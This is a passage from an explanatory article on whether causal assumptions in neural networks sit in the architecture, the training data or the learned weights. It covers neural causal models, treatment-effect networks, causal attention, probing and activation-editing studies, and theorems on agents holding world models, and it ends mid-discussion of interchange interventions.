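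2. Two sub-networks share a source of noise only if the graph allows their variables to have a hidden common cause.

Training adjusts the weights inside the sub-networks but can't add a connection between them. An intervention on X works as in any other SCM, with a constant replacing the sub-network for X.

The designer makes causal assumptions by leaving connections out. If there is no arrow from X to Y, X can't directly affect Y. Including the arrow doesn't assume an effect, because the sub-network for Y can learn to ignore X. Xia and colleagues prove that these restrictions don't exclude the correct interventional answers if the graph is right, because for any SCM with that graph, some NCM with the same wiring gives all the same answers.

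For the exercise survey, the possible designs give these answers:

| Wiring | Chance that Y=1 after do(X=1) |
|---|---|
| X feeds Y, no shared noise (model A) | 0.8 |
| Y feeds X, no shared noise (model B) | 0.5 |
| Shared noise only (model C) | 0.5 |
| X feeds Y, and they share noise | Anything from 0.4 to 0.9 |

The first three designs give the same answers as models A, B and C, for the same reasons. All four designs can fit the survey perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that a design's wiring is correct. With more variables, the data can sometimes count against a design. For example, a graph with no route between two variables implies that they are independent, so a correlation between them would refute the graph.

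### Where the interval comes from

The last design in the table allows both an effect of exercise and a hidden common cause. Suppose the shared noise U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sub-network for X outputs 1 when U is below 0.5. The sub-network for Y receives both X and U. One way for it to fit the survey is as follows:

| U | X | Y | Y if we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
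| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Undetermined |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 0 | Undetermined |

In training, the sub-network for Y never receives X=1 together with a U above 0.5, because X is always 0 there. The data therefore place no limit on its output for that combination, but do(X=1) produces exactly that combination for half the population. If r is the share of non-exercisers who would sleep well if they exercised, then

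P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 + 0.5r.

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, this wiring allows the same full range, from 0.4 to 0.9, as the survey does without a graph. Model A corresponds to r = 0.8, and model C to r = 0.2.

By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The average effect of exercise is the difference between the two probabilities, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.8. This wiring therefore doesn't determine whether exercise helps.

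Adding a variable can narrow such an interval to a single value. In the diet example, Xia and colleagues add a measurement of sodium intake and a graph in which diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. The graph still allows a hidden common cause of diet and blood pressure, but that cause doesn't directly affect sodium. Every NCM that is wired to match this graph and fits the data now gives the correct 47%. This is possible because the graph has no direct arrow from diet to blood pressure, and sodium shares no noise with either of them.

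### Training one network up and the other down

It's easy to overlook that an answer is undetermined, because a single trained NCM always returns a number. Xia and colleagues' algorithm checks by training two NCMs with the same wiring on the same data. Besides fitting the data, one tries to make the causal effect as large as possible and the other tries to make it as small as possible. For each record v, their losses are

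−log P(v) − λ log P(y | do(x)) for the high one, and

−log P(v) − λ log(1 − P(y | do(x))) for the low one.

The term log P(v) rewards fitting the data, and λ sets how strongly the two networks are pushed apart. If λ is too small, the networks may not move apart even when they could, and if it is too large, they fit the data less well. The team therefore starts with λ at 1 and reduces it to 0.001 during training.

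If the two networks reach the same effect, the wiring and the data determine it, and the algorithm returns the value. Otherwise it reports failure. For the exercise survey, both networks would reach 0.8 with the wiring of model A and 0.5 with that of model B. With the wiring that allows both an effect and a hidden common cause, one network would reach 0.9 and the other 0.4. Xia and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and unlimited data, the algorithm succeeds exactly when the effect is identifiable from the graph.

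They tested it on eight graphs, four of which made the effect identifiable. For each graph, they generated 20 datasets of 10,000 records from randomly chosen SCMs. The gap between the two networks slowly shrank towards zero when the effect was identifiable, but grew quickly and stayed large when it wasn't. One of the graphs had the same form as the last design for the exercise survey, and the algorithm was right about it every time. In practice the gap never reaches exactly zero, so the team had to choose a cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05.

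In another experiment, they compared NCMs with a network that had no causal structure built in and treated P(y | do(x)) as equal to P(y | x). With more data, both fitted the observations better, but only the NCMs learned the correct effect on all four identifiable graphs. The other network succeeded only on the graph where the two probabilities were equal.

The NCMs had the correct graph in all these tests, so the results don't show what happens when the designer gets the graph wrong. An NCM with the wiring of model A would return 0.8 even if model B were true, and the two networks would still give identical answers. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the graph has to come from elsewhere, and that observational data generally can't supply all of it.

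More recent studies have found the intervals hard to compute accurately. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, report that existing neural methods have limited accuracy because training becomes difficult when the networks must fit the data almost exactly. They instead train networks while pushing the estimated effect up or down with a range of moderate strengths, then extrapolate to what the effect would be with no push. This brought the estimates closer to the known intervals on their test problems. Their method also takes the graph as given.

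The method needs a further assumption when variables are continuous. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, prove that it finds the right interval if training limits how steeply each sub-network's output can change with its inputs. They also show that without this limit it can fail even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that the true equations obey the same kind of limit, which is a claim about how the data arose.

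### When a convenient formula decides the answer

A designer can also introduce a causal assumption by accident. Xia and colleagues give an example of a design that allows X to affect Y and allows the two to share a hidden common cause. To keep training easy, it restricts the form of the equations, leaving only four numbers to learn for two variables. Y then equals X unless certain values of the noise flip it.

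On the exercise survey, every version of this design that fits the data gives 0.8. The two-network algorithm would therefore report that the effect is identifiable, although the graph alone allows any value from 0.4 to 0.9. This happens because the formula makes everyone's sleep depend on exercise, as in the original version of model A. The design can't represent a person who would sleep equally well with or without exercise, so it excludes model C even though its wiring includes a hidden common cause.

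### Separate heads for treated and untreated people

Many networks for estimating treatment effects have a less specific causal design. TARNet, described in *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), processes each person's recorded characteristics in shared layers, which feed two output branches called heads. One head predicts the outcome with treatment and the other predicts it without. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. *Perfect Match* (2018) extends the design to several treatments and trains each treatment's head only on people who received that treatment.

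Separate heads serve a practical purpose. *Pareto-Optimal Estimation and Policy Learning on Short-term and Long-term Treatment Effects* (2024) explains that the treatment is a single number whose influence can get lost when the network also receives many other characteristics. Separate heads preserve that influence, but they don't make the difference between the heads' predictions causal.

With no other characteristics in the exercise survey, the two heads would learn 0.8 and 0.2, giving an estimated effect of 0.6, which is correct only in model A. If the analyst instead made sleep the treatment and exercise the outcome, the heads would again learn 0.8 and 0.2, giving an estimated effect of sleep on exercise of 0.6. None of the three models makes both estimates correct. The choice of treatment and outcome is therefore part of the causal assumption, and the analyst makes it before the network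 receives any data.

*Perfect Match* lists three further assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. This rules out hidden confounders.
- Every type of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. Otherwise one of the heads has to guess about people unlike any it trained on.
- One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.

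The first two together are called strong ignorability. According to *Adversarial Distribution Balancing for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), observational data can't show whether it holds, so researchers have to justify it from knowledge of the subject.

If model C is true and the survey records each person's job, TARNet can give the right answer. For each type of job, both heads would learn the same rate of good sleep, so the estimated effect would be zero. But somebody had to decide to include jobs in the data and assume that nothing else confounded exercise and sleep.

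Later designs change the estimation but need the same assumptions. Dragonnet, which *DR-VIDAL* (2023) compares with TARNet, adds a third head that predicts how likely each person is to receive the treatment. This doesn't help with a confounder that is missing from the data either. DRNet handles treatments that come in different doses by giving each range of doses its own head. Xia and colleagues remark that with most such networks the causal reasoning has "already happened outside the network itself".

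### What "causal" attention means

Plain transformers have no causal graph built into their architecture and no separate heads for different treatments. The name of their "causal attention" component has little to do with cause and effect.

In causal attention, "causal" refers only to the order of the tokens. A mask sets the weight on every later token to zero, so each position can use only itself and the tokens before it. The network can then learn to predict each next token without access to the answer.

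Text often describes events in reverse order. In the sentence "She slept well because she had exercised", the effect comes before the cause, and the network uses "slept well" to help predict "exercised". This is a reasonable way to predict text, and it doesn't require the assumption that sleep affects exercise.

Suppose a small transformer trains on the survey, with each person as a sequence of two tokens. If the exercise token comes first, the network learns that half of people exercise and that 80% of those sleep well. If the sleep token comes first, it learns that half of people sleep well and that 80% of those exercise. Either way, the share who do both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the rest of the table also matches the survey.

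A difference appears only when someone uses the network to simulate an intervention, by overwriting the exercise token with a 1 and letting the network generate the other token. If exercise comes first, the network generates good sleep 80% of the time, as in model A. If sleep comes first, the network has already generated it before anyone overwrites exercise, so the figure stays at 50%, as in model B. The mask enforces whatever column order it is given, and that order becomes a causal assumption only because the user treats an overwritten token as an intervention.

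### A graph that training writes into attention

A plain transformer can still learn a graph from data. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves this for a simplified transformer with two attention layers. The training sequences come from a hidden graph over positions, where each position has at most one parent, always an earlier one. For instance, the token in position 4 might depend on the one in position 2. The graph is the same for every sequence, but each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for how a token depends on its parent. The last token is random, and the network has to predict what would follow from it.

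To do this well, the network has to find earlier positions whose parent matches the last token in the sequence, and check which tokens those positions contain. This requires information about each position's parent. Nichani and colleagues prove that training puts this information in the first attention layer, where each position comes to attend almost entirely to its parent. The second layer then finds the matching positions.

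The proof depends on how much information two tokens share. Each step in a chain adds randomness, so if position 1 affects position 2 and position 2 affects position 4, the token in position 4 shares more information with the token in position 2 than with the one in position 1. Nichani and colleagues show that the training signal for each attention weight follows the amount of shared information. The weight on the direct parent therefore grows fastest and eventually displaces the others.

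In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, the same architecture learned different graphs depending on the training data. But the direction of the arrows did not come from the data. They assume that every arrow points forward in the sequence, and the mask allows attention only to earlier positions. They note that the training process mimics the Chow–Liu algorithm, a classical way to recover a tree-shaped graph from pairwise statistics, in the case where the order of the variables is already known.

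This matters because shared information is symmetrical. The measure in the proof, χ² mutual information, is 0.36 for the survey table whichever column comes first. A network that learned in this way would learn an arrow from exercise to sleep if exercise came first, and from sleep to exercise if sleep did. It would also learn an arrow under model C, because the hidden variable W isn't in the sequence. Training recovers a graph of dependencies, which is a causal graph only if the order is causal and there are no hidden common causes. The same caution applies to causal graphs that researchers read from the attention of trained GPT models.

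The proof is also limited to graphs with one parent per position and to training the two layers one after the other. For graphs with several parents, the evidence comes from experiments, in which different parts of the attention layer learned different parents.

### Does a preference for simplicity count as an assumption?

When the data and architecture allow several solutions, training still arrives at one of them. Neural networks tend to learn simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well, a tendency that *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls simplicity bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a stronger simplicity bias in transformers than in LSTMs. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias depends on design choices as well as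 the optimiser, particularly on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

In the exercise survey, a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose model A over model B, since they differ only in which variable is the cause. It could count against model C, which has an extra variable. But a network that rejected hidden variables for simplicity would treat every correlation as a direct effect, which is a strong causal assumption.

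The bias could affect an NCM less predictably if the NCM allows both an effect and a hidden common cause. If we train one copy without pushing the effect up or down, the sub-network for Y can fit the survey by using X and ignoring the shared noise, which gives an answer of 0.8, or by using the shared noise and ignoring X, which gives 0.5. Each solution ignores one input, so it isn't obvious which is simpler. Training might favour X because it is already 0 or 1, while the noise is a continuous number that the network has to divide at some threshold. The answer would then depend on how the designer encoded the inputs rather than on anything about exercise.

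Two SCMs that fit the same data can differ more in simplicity when the variables are continuous. In Montagna and colleagues' example, a linear SCM in one direction and a nonlinear SCM in the other produced the same data. A preference for simple equations would choose the linear one. This would be a good rule if equations in nature tend to be simpler in the direction from cause to effect, but data that both SCMs fit perfectly can't show whether that is true.

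The bias is a fact about training, not about the world, but anyone who trusts an answer that depends on it is assuming that the simpler of two equally good causal models is more likely to be true. The bias's success at prediction only weakly supports this assumption. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* points out that every learning algorithm needs some bias to "fill the gaps" between training examples, and new examples can show whether a network filled those gaps well. But more survey responses can't show whether a network correctly inferred the effects of assigning exercise from observations of people who exercise.

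If retraining a network with different starting weights or another optimiser changes its answer, the change can reveal that the answer depends on such a preference. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since all the runs may share the same bias. Xia and colleagues' pair of networks is a better test because it searches for solutions that ordinary training would miss.

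## Do learned weights hold a causal model that the answers depend on?

If training has given a network a causal model that its answers depend on, its weights should contain the details of that model, and changing those details should change the answers. Finding the details in the weights isn't enough, because a network could store a causal graph that doesn't affect its answers.

### 59,049 small worlds

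Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested both conditions on a transformer trained from scratch. They generated every SCM of one simple kind. Each has four variables, and each variable is a constant, plus or minus some of the earlier variables, plus Gaussian noise:

V_j = w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i + U_j.

An SCM of this kind has four constants and six possible arrows, each with a coefficient. Each of these ten numbers is −1, 0 or 1, where a coefficient of 0 means no arrow, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 SCMs.

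The network trained only to predict the next token of text in a made-up language. Every string of text starts with a marker for its type and a four-letter code, such as ARTQ, that stands for one SCM. There are two types:

- A DATA string sets up to two variables from outside and lists the values that all four variables then took, noise included.
- An INFERENCE string gives one or two observed values and up to two changes, followed by the correct mean and standard deviation of what each variable would have been.

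The second type contains worked counterfactuals. Suppose an SCM includes the equation V2 = V1 + U2. If we observe V1 = 2 and V2 = 2.1, the noise U2 must have been 0.1. If V1 had been −1, V2 would therefore have been −0.9.

In each of 300 rounds of training, the network received ten new strings of each type for nearly every SCM. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs it received only DATA strings, so it never trained on a counterfactual answer about them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then asked it counterfactual questions about these SCMs and compared its errors with those of a baseline that gives the same average answer to every question.

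| SCMs in the test | Network's average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with both types of string | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Trained with DATA strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

These errors are in the predicted means, and the predicted standard deviations were also almost exact. The network can't have memorized the answers for the 1,000 SCMs, because the training text didn't contain them. It must have inferred each SCM from noisy records of interventions and then applied a method of counterfactual inference that it had learned from other SCMs.

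This contradicts the strict form of Zečević and colleagues' parrot conjecture, at least for this network, because its training data contained what it needed to find the answers but not the answers themselves.

### Reading the stored numbers and changing one

Butkus and Kriegeskorte next looked for the ten numbers inside the network. They recorded its activations, the values it computes while processing an input, just after it had read the four-letter code. They then used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, to tell whether each number was −1, 0 or 1. They trained the probes on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on 1,000 others, all from the group with both types of string. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

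| Number in the SCM | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for V1 | 49% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| Arrow from V1 to V2 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 72% |
| Arrow from V1 to V4 | 35% | 38% | 45% | 64% |
| Constant for V4 | 34% | 42% | 50% | 46% |

The network seems to retrieve the SCM gradually as the code passes through its layers. But the probes found much less than the network must have used. They recovered the constant for V4 only half the time, yet the network's answers about V4 were nearly perfect. The probes were linear, meaning they could only take a weighted sum of the activations, so they would miss anything the network stored in a more complicated form. The network may also retrieve some of the numbers later, when it processes the question.

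A probe can find a number that the network doesn't use, so the team changed one to see whether the answers changed too. In a question about the SCM called ARTQ, which has no arrow from V1 to V2, they adjusted the activations in layer 3 step by step until the probe detected one with weight 1. The network's predictions for the four variables then matched the correct answers for an SCM with that arrow.

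The edit is better evidence than the probes that the answers depend on a causal model, because it changed the answers in the way the altered SCM predicts. But it is only one example, and it was made in a layer where the probe decoded that arrow correctly just 40% of the time. The edit may therefore have changed something other than the way the network usually represents the arrow.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte presented a longer version at NeurIPS 2025, with the same two main findings. In a thread announcing it, Butkus (2025) mentions nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, and says the longer version has more quantitative results on the edits. He lists as open questions whether the findings extend to real language models and to more complex causal structures.

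### The weights as a store

The experiment is unusually good evidence of where the causal assumptions are stored, because the prompt contains so little. Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe the SCM codes as arbitrary, so a prompt that begins with ARTQ and asks a question gives no clue to which arrows that SCM has. The architecture is a standard transformer with no graph built in. The details of 59,049 SCMs must therefore be in the weights, and the code in the prompt selects which set the model uses. The words "exercise" and "sleep" would work the same way in a language model that had learned about them from articles.

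The training strings supplied all of the network's causal assumptions. Every SCM was linear and had independent noise, so none had a hidden confounder. Arrows always ran from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the network never had to choose between the equivalents of models A and B. A marker identified every intervention. The INFERENCE strings contained examples of counterfactual reasoning on 58,049 SCMs of the same kind as the 1,000 in the test.

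The last of these matters most, because even perfect experiments leave counterfactuals undetermined. Compare V2 = V1 + U2 with an SCM in which the noise changes sign whenever V1 is negative. Gaussian noise with mean zero has the same distribution when its sign is reversed, so each possible DATA string has the same probability under both SCMs. Yet if we observe V1 = 2 and V2 = 2.1, the first SCM implies that V2 would have been −0.9 had V1 been −1, and the second implies −1.1. The network would presumably answer −0.9 for both, because it trained only on SCMs with additive noise. It was right about the 1,000 SCMs partly because the experimenters had drawn them from the family that the worked examples described.

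Butkus and Kriegeskorte dispute the claim that networks trained to predict can't get beyond associations, and their result is strong evidence against it. But the result doesn't show that weights can acquire causal assumptions that the training data lacked.

### Reading a graph from attention

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) look for causal structure in networks that others had trained on board games. They use no probes and instead propose that a transformer's attention can be read as a causal graph over its input tokens.

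In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted sum of values computed from itself and earlier tokens. Similarly, each variable in a linear structural causal model is a weighted sum of its own noise and the noise of every variable upstream of it. Rohekar and colleagues equate the two formulas, so that an attention weight stands for the total influence of one token on another, including influence that passes through tokens in between.

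Take a sequence of three tokens. The second puts a third of its attention on the first token and two thirds on itself. The third token puts 12.5% on the first, 25% on the second and 62.5% on itself. Dividing each row by the token's attention to itself gives these influences:

- first on second: 0.5
- second on third: 0.4
- first on third: 0.2

The path from the first token through the second to the third gives an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is the first token's entire influence on the third, so the graph has no direct arrow between them. In practice, the team converts the attention weights into correlations and runs statistical tests for this kind of independence. It does this separately for each attention head, which is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer.

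This reading needs several assumptions. The relations between tokens have to be linear with Gaussian noise. Independence in the attention weights has to reflect a missing causal connection, which is the faithfulness assumption. The graph's order has to match the order of the tokens, because the mask prevents attention to later ones. Each sequence has its own set of SCMs, one per head in the last attention layer, rather than a single SCM for the whole game. The method does allow for hidden confounders by leaving some arrows undecided. Rohekar and colleagues say that attention captures associations and "supports only rung-1 inference", the observational layer, and that causal conclusions follow only under the added assumptions.

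They tested the idea on two networks, one trained on about 132,000 games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million games of chess. Neither had been given the rules. The test games were random legal moves, which look quite unlike play by people trying to win. For each game, they scored how clearly the attention weights separated dependent moves from independent ones. Both networks were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high.

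An easy position might produce both clear attention patterns and legal moves, which would explain the relationship even if the model doesn't use a causal graph. The score also measures how clear-cut a graph is, not how accurate it is. In the comparison of games by length, the difference between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant only for sequences of 15 to 22 moves.

In a second experiment, the team switched off a proportion of the attention heads for each game. Removing the heads with the least clear structure did less damage to the legality of moves than removing those with the clearest, so the heads with clear structure matter more to the output. This may be because they contain a causal graph, or because heads with sharp attention patterns tend to affect the output more, whatever they compute.

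Other studies also extract graphs from networks trained on sequences, and they rely on order in much the same way. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences if the sequences satisfy standard causal assumptions and come in temporal order. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reads delayed effects from forecasting networks by tracing each prediction back to earlier inputs, again under assumptions that make the effects identifiable. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart use an already trained network to find causes in a single stream of events, such as a vehicle's diagnostic codes. According to them, such a network implicitly learns which events are independent of which others, given the rest.

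A diary that recorded afternoon exercise and then the night's sleep would rule out model B, but not model C.

Independence alone narrows down the causal model even less. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 transformers with only 4,051 weights each, trained on sequences generated by common causes. In their predictions, once the common cause is known, its effects carry no further information about each other, as a common-cause graph implies. This was true even in contexts held out of training. Model C implies the same independence if we record W, but so does a chain in which exercise leads to an easier job and the job leads to better sleep, even though exercise improves sleep in the chain and has no effect on it in model C.

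### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to make good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof relies on the agent's behaviour, without inspecting the network, and holds for any architecture and training method.

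An example with exercise and sleep shows how behaviour can reveal a causal model. An agent has to guess whether a randomly chosen person will sleep well, and it scores a point if it is right. We tell it that with probability q we will make the person sleep badly, and that otherwise we will make the person exercise. The chance of good sleep is then

(1 − q) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

In model A this is 0.8 × (1 − q), so the best guess changes from "well" to "badly" when q passes 0.375. In models B and C it is 0.5 × (1 − q), so "badly" is the best guess as soon as q is above zero. Anyone who varies q and finds that the agent switches at 0.375 can calculate the interventional probability from its guesses alone, as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

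The proof generalises this procedure. It queries the agent about many mixtures of interventions, notes where the decision switches, and reconstructs the causal graph and its probabilities from the switching points. The premises are demanding:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A guess about sleep meets this condition, but a prescription wouldn't. Richens and Everitt expect that this premise can be dropped.
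2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single choice is always right.
3. The agent's regret, the payoff it loses compared with the best possible decision, stays small under every mixture of local interventions on the environment. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without regard to the other variables. The list includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.

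The agent may know which change has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards. The theorem also has exceptions, but they have zero volume, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

If the agent is allowed some regret, the reconstruction becomes approximate. Suppose it may lose up to 0.05 points per guess. In model A, it could then switch slightly too early or too late, and the estimate could be between about 0.76 and 0.84. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak arrows. The theorem also covers only the variables that affect the payoff. Models B and C lead to the same guesses here, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. If its score depended on exercise instead, it would.

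Richens and Everitt describe such an agent's decisions as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This claim is weak enough that an enormous lookup table listing the right guess for every change would satisfy the theorem, although it contains no graph and calculates nothing. If a network with frozen weights passed the test with prompts that stated only the change, the causal information would have to be somewhere in the network, but the theorem doesn't establish its form.

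It also doesn't show how the agent could have acquired that information. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model from training data that don't identify it, however strong the incentive. So no amount of training on the exercise survey alone could guarantee an agent that passes the test.

### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

A high score on a causal benchmark isn't enough to apply the theorem to a language model, because it doesn't establish the third premise. A benchmark asks a limited number of questions about a few interventions, while the theorem requires good decisions under all mixtures of interventions, on hidden variables like W as well as recorded ones. The theorem also requires low regret for each change separately, and a high average score can include complete failure on one kind of change.

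Benchmark questions also tend to be too coarse. The answer to "Would most people sleep well if everyone exercised?" is yes whether the true proportion is 0.55 or 0.95. The reconstruction gets its precision from the exact point at which a decision switches, which few benchmark questions are designed to find. A model can also recall the answers to a fixed set of questions individually, though this gets harder as the number of changes grows.

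Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Passing a medical exam, which tests a sample of this knowledge, is some evidence that the doctor has it, but it isn't proof under the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller range of changes still implies some causal knowledge, though a less complete model.

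### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is a sequel that varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows an action in a given state never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

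The team proves that such an agent's choices determine the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

To estimate how often an action works, we offer the agent a choice between two bets on a long series of attempts, say 100. Going left first is a bet that the action will succeed at most k times, and going right first is a bet that it will succeed more than k times. A competent agent goes right when k is small and left when k is large. If the action works 80% of the time, the agent switches at about k = 80, so we can estimate the success rate from the switching point. When δ is 0.1, this estimate is within 0.19 of the true rate for goals of 11 steps and within 0.06 for goals of 101 steps.

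This result requires long goals. The team also proves that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve with its first action, even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent tested failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's premise. The team still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

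These probabilities are causal in that they describe what happens when the agent acts, but they can leave open how the parts of the world affect each other. Suppose the state consists of whether a person exercises and whether the person sleeps well, and that after some action the four possible states for the next day have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as in the survey. An agent can plan perfectly with these numbers without knowing whether exercise affects sleep or sleep affects exercise. It would need to know the direction only if someone else started to assign exercise, which is a change in the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

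So an agent could meet the premises of the 2025 theorem and still be unable to tell model A from model B. The theorem also proves only that the agent's choices encode the probabilities. As the team notes, it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan.

### When the activations and the answer disagree

Researchers can measure the difference between a language model encoding a causal claim and using it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave 80 yes-or-no questions from the CLadder benchmark to eight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The prompts described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer was the one that followed from the prompt.

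The models answered yes-or-no questions correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time, mostly no better than chance. A linear probe on the same models' activations recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, even though it was trained only on questions where the prompt agreed with common sense. Larger models also had this gap between their answers and the probe's.

Accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. In one comparison, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 was right 26% of the time on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy rose to 99% when it had to choose between two labelled options whose arrows pointed in opposite directions. The encoded direction therefore reaches the output in some formats. Letting the model reason step by step also helped considerably.

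Ding and Zhang then tested whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Deleting the relevant direction from the activations removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a commonsense question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the activations along the relevant direction did not reliably change the yes-or-no answer. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. This is limited evidence that the model uses the information, because replacing a whole late activation may simply copy the other question's answer.

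For the question of location, the most important detail is that the probe was reading a claim from the prompt. No model had learned in training that smoking prevents lung cancer. The activations held the prompt's version, and the yes-or-no answer tended to follow the commonsense version, which must have come from the weights. An assumption that a probe finds in the activations is therefore not necessarily one that the weights store. (Which of the two versions should win, and when it does, is a separate matter.)

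Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the main comparison the right answer partly coincided with the format of the question, so the probe could have picked up some of its accuracy from the wording. They rest their claim about the probe on a stricter set of questions, which separate a direct effect from a common cause and from mere correlation. The results on these questions support the probe but show no gap between it and the model's stated answers. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, both were right every time, with the model answering "yes" to 24 out of 24 questions for each kind of direct effect and to none of the rest.

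When the probe was trained without two of these kinds of question, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, but the model still answered correctly. In that case, the model's answers depended on something the probe did not detect.

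## How far can inspecting a network show which causal model it uses?

Researchers who look inside a network for causal structure may want to know how the network itself works, including which activations affect which others and how they lead to the answer. They may instead want to know which causal assumptions about the world its answers rely on, such as that exercise affects sleep. Experiments on activations directly test accounts of how the network works, but they provide evidence about its assumptions only if some part of the network represents a claim about the world.

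A network might treat "if everyone exercised" as "among those who exercise", so that it only divides 0.4 by 0.5 and outputs 0.8. When asked what would happen if everyone slept well, it does the same with the columns swapped. We could confirm each step by experiment and have a complete causal account of the network, even though nothing in it represents an arrow between exercise and sleep.

### From reading out to changing

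A probe can find a property that the network doesn't use. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that detects a plural subject in a language model's activations. To find out whether plurality is why the model produced "run" rather than "runs", we have to change the activations so that they represent a singular subject, and see whether the verb changes.

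A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Jin and Rinard (2024) report in *Latent Causal Probing* that John Hewitt and Percy Liang found probes trained on randomised labels to be about as accurate, on certain tasks, as probes trained on the real ones. High accuracy on such a task is weak evidence about the network. The random labels serve as a control task, and the probe is better judged by how much more accurate it is on the real labels.

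Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, probed and then edited the activations of a transformer trained on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached at most about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The edits made the digit the network was about to place appear to be already present in that cell's row, column and box. The network's top choice changed in 99% of cases. With edits in layers 3 and 4, about three quarters of the new choices were legal moves on the original board, so the edits had not simply disrupted the network.

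This is good evidence about how the network computes its moves, but it doesn't show any causal assumption about the world, because Sudoku involves no causes. If two cells share a row, a 5 in either one rules out a 5 in the other.

### An interchange intervention by hand

Changing one property and seeing the output change doesn't show what the network does with that property. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed for neural networks, tests a whole proposed algorithm. Researchers match the algorithm's intermediate steps to parts of the network, swap the activations of those parts between two runs, and check whether the output is what the algorithm predicts. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching.

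One of the standard test problems, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, also use, has four items as input. The answer is "yes" if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal, and "no" otherwise. (The items are short lists of numbers in the experiments, but single digits will do here.)

We hypothesize that the network first checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with the result for the right pair. On the input 3, 3, 5, 2, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". On 4, 7, 6, 6, only the right pair matches, so the answer is again "no". We then copy the activations that supposedly hold the left pair's result from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run continues as though neither pair matched, and the network outputs "yes". The answer to both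 original inputs is "no", so we can't have just copied the second run's answer.

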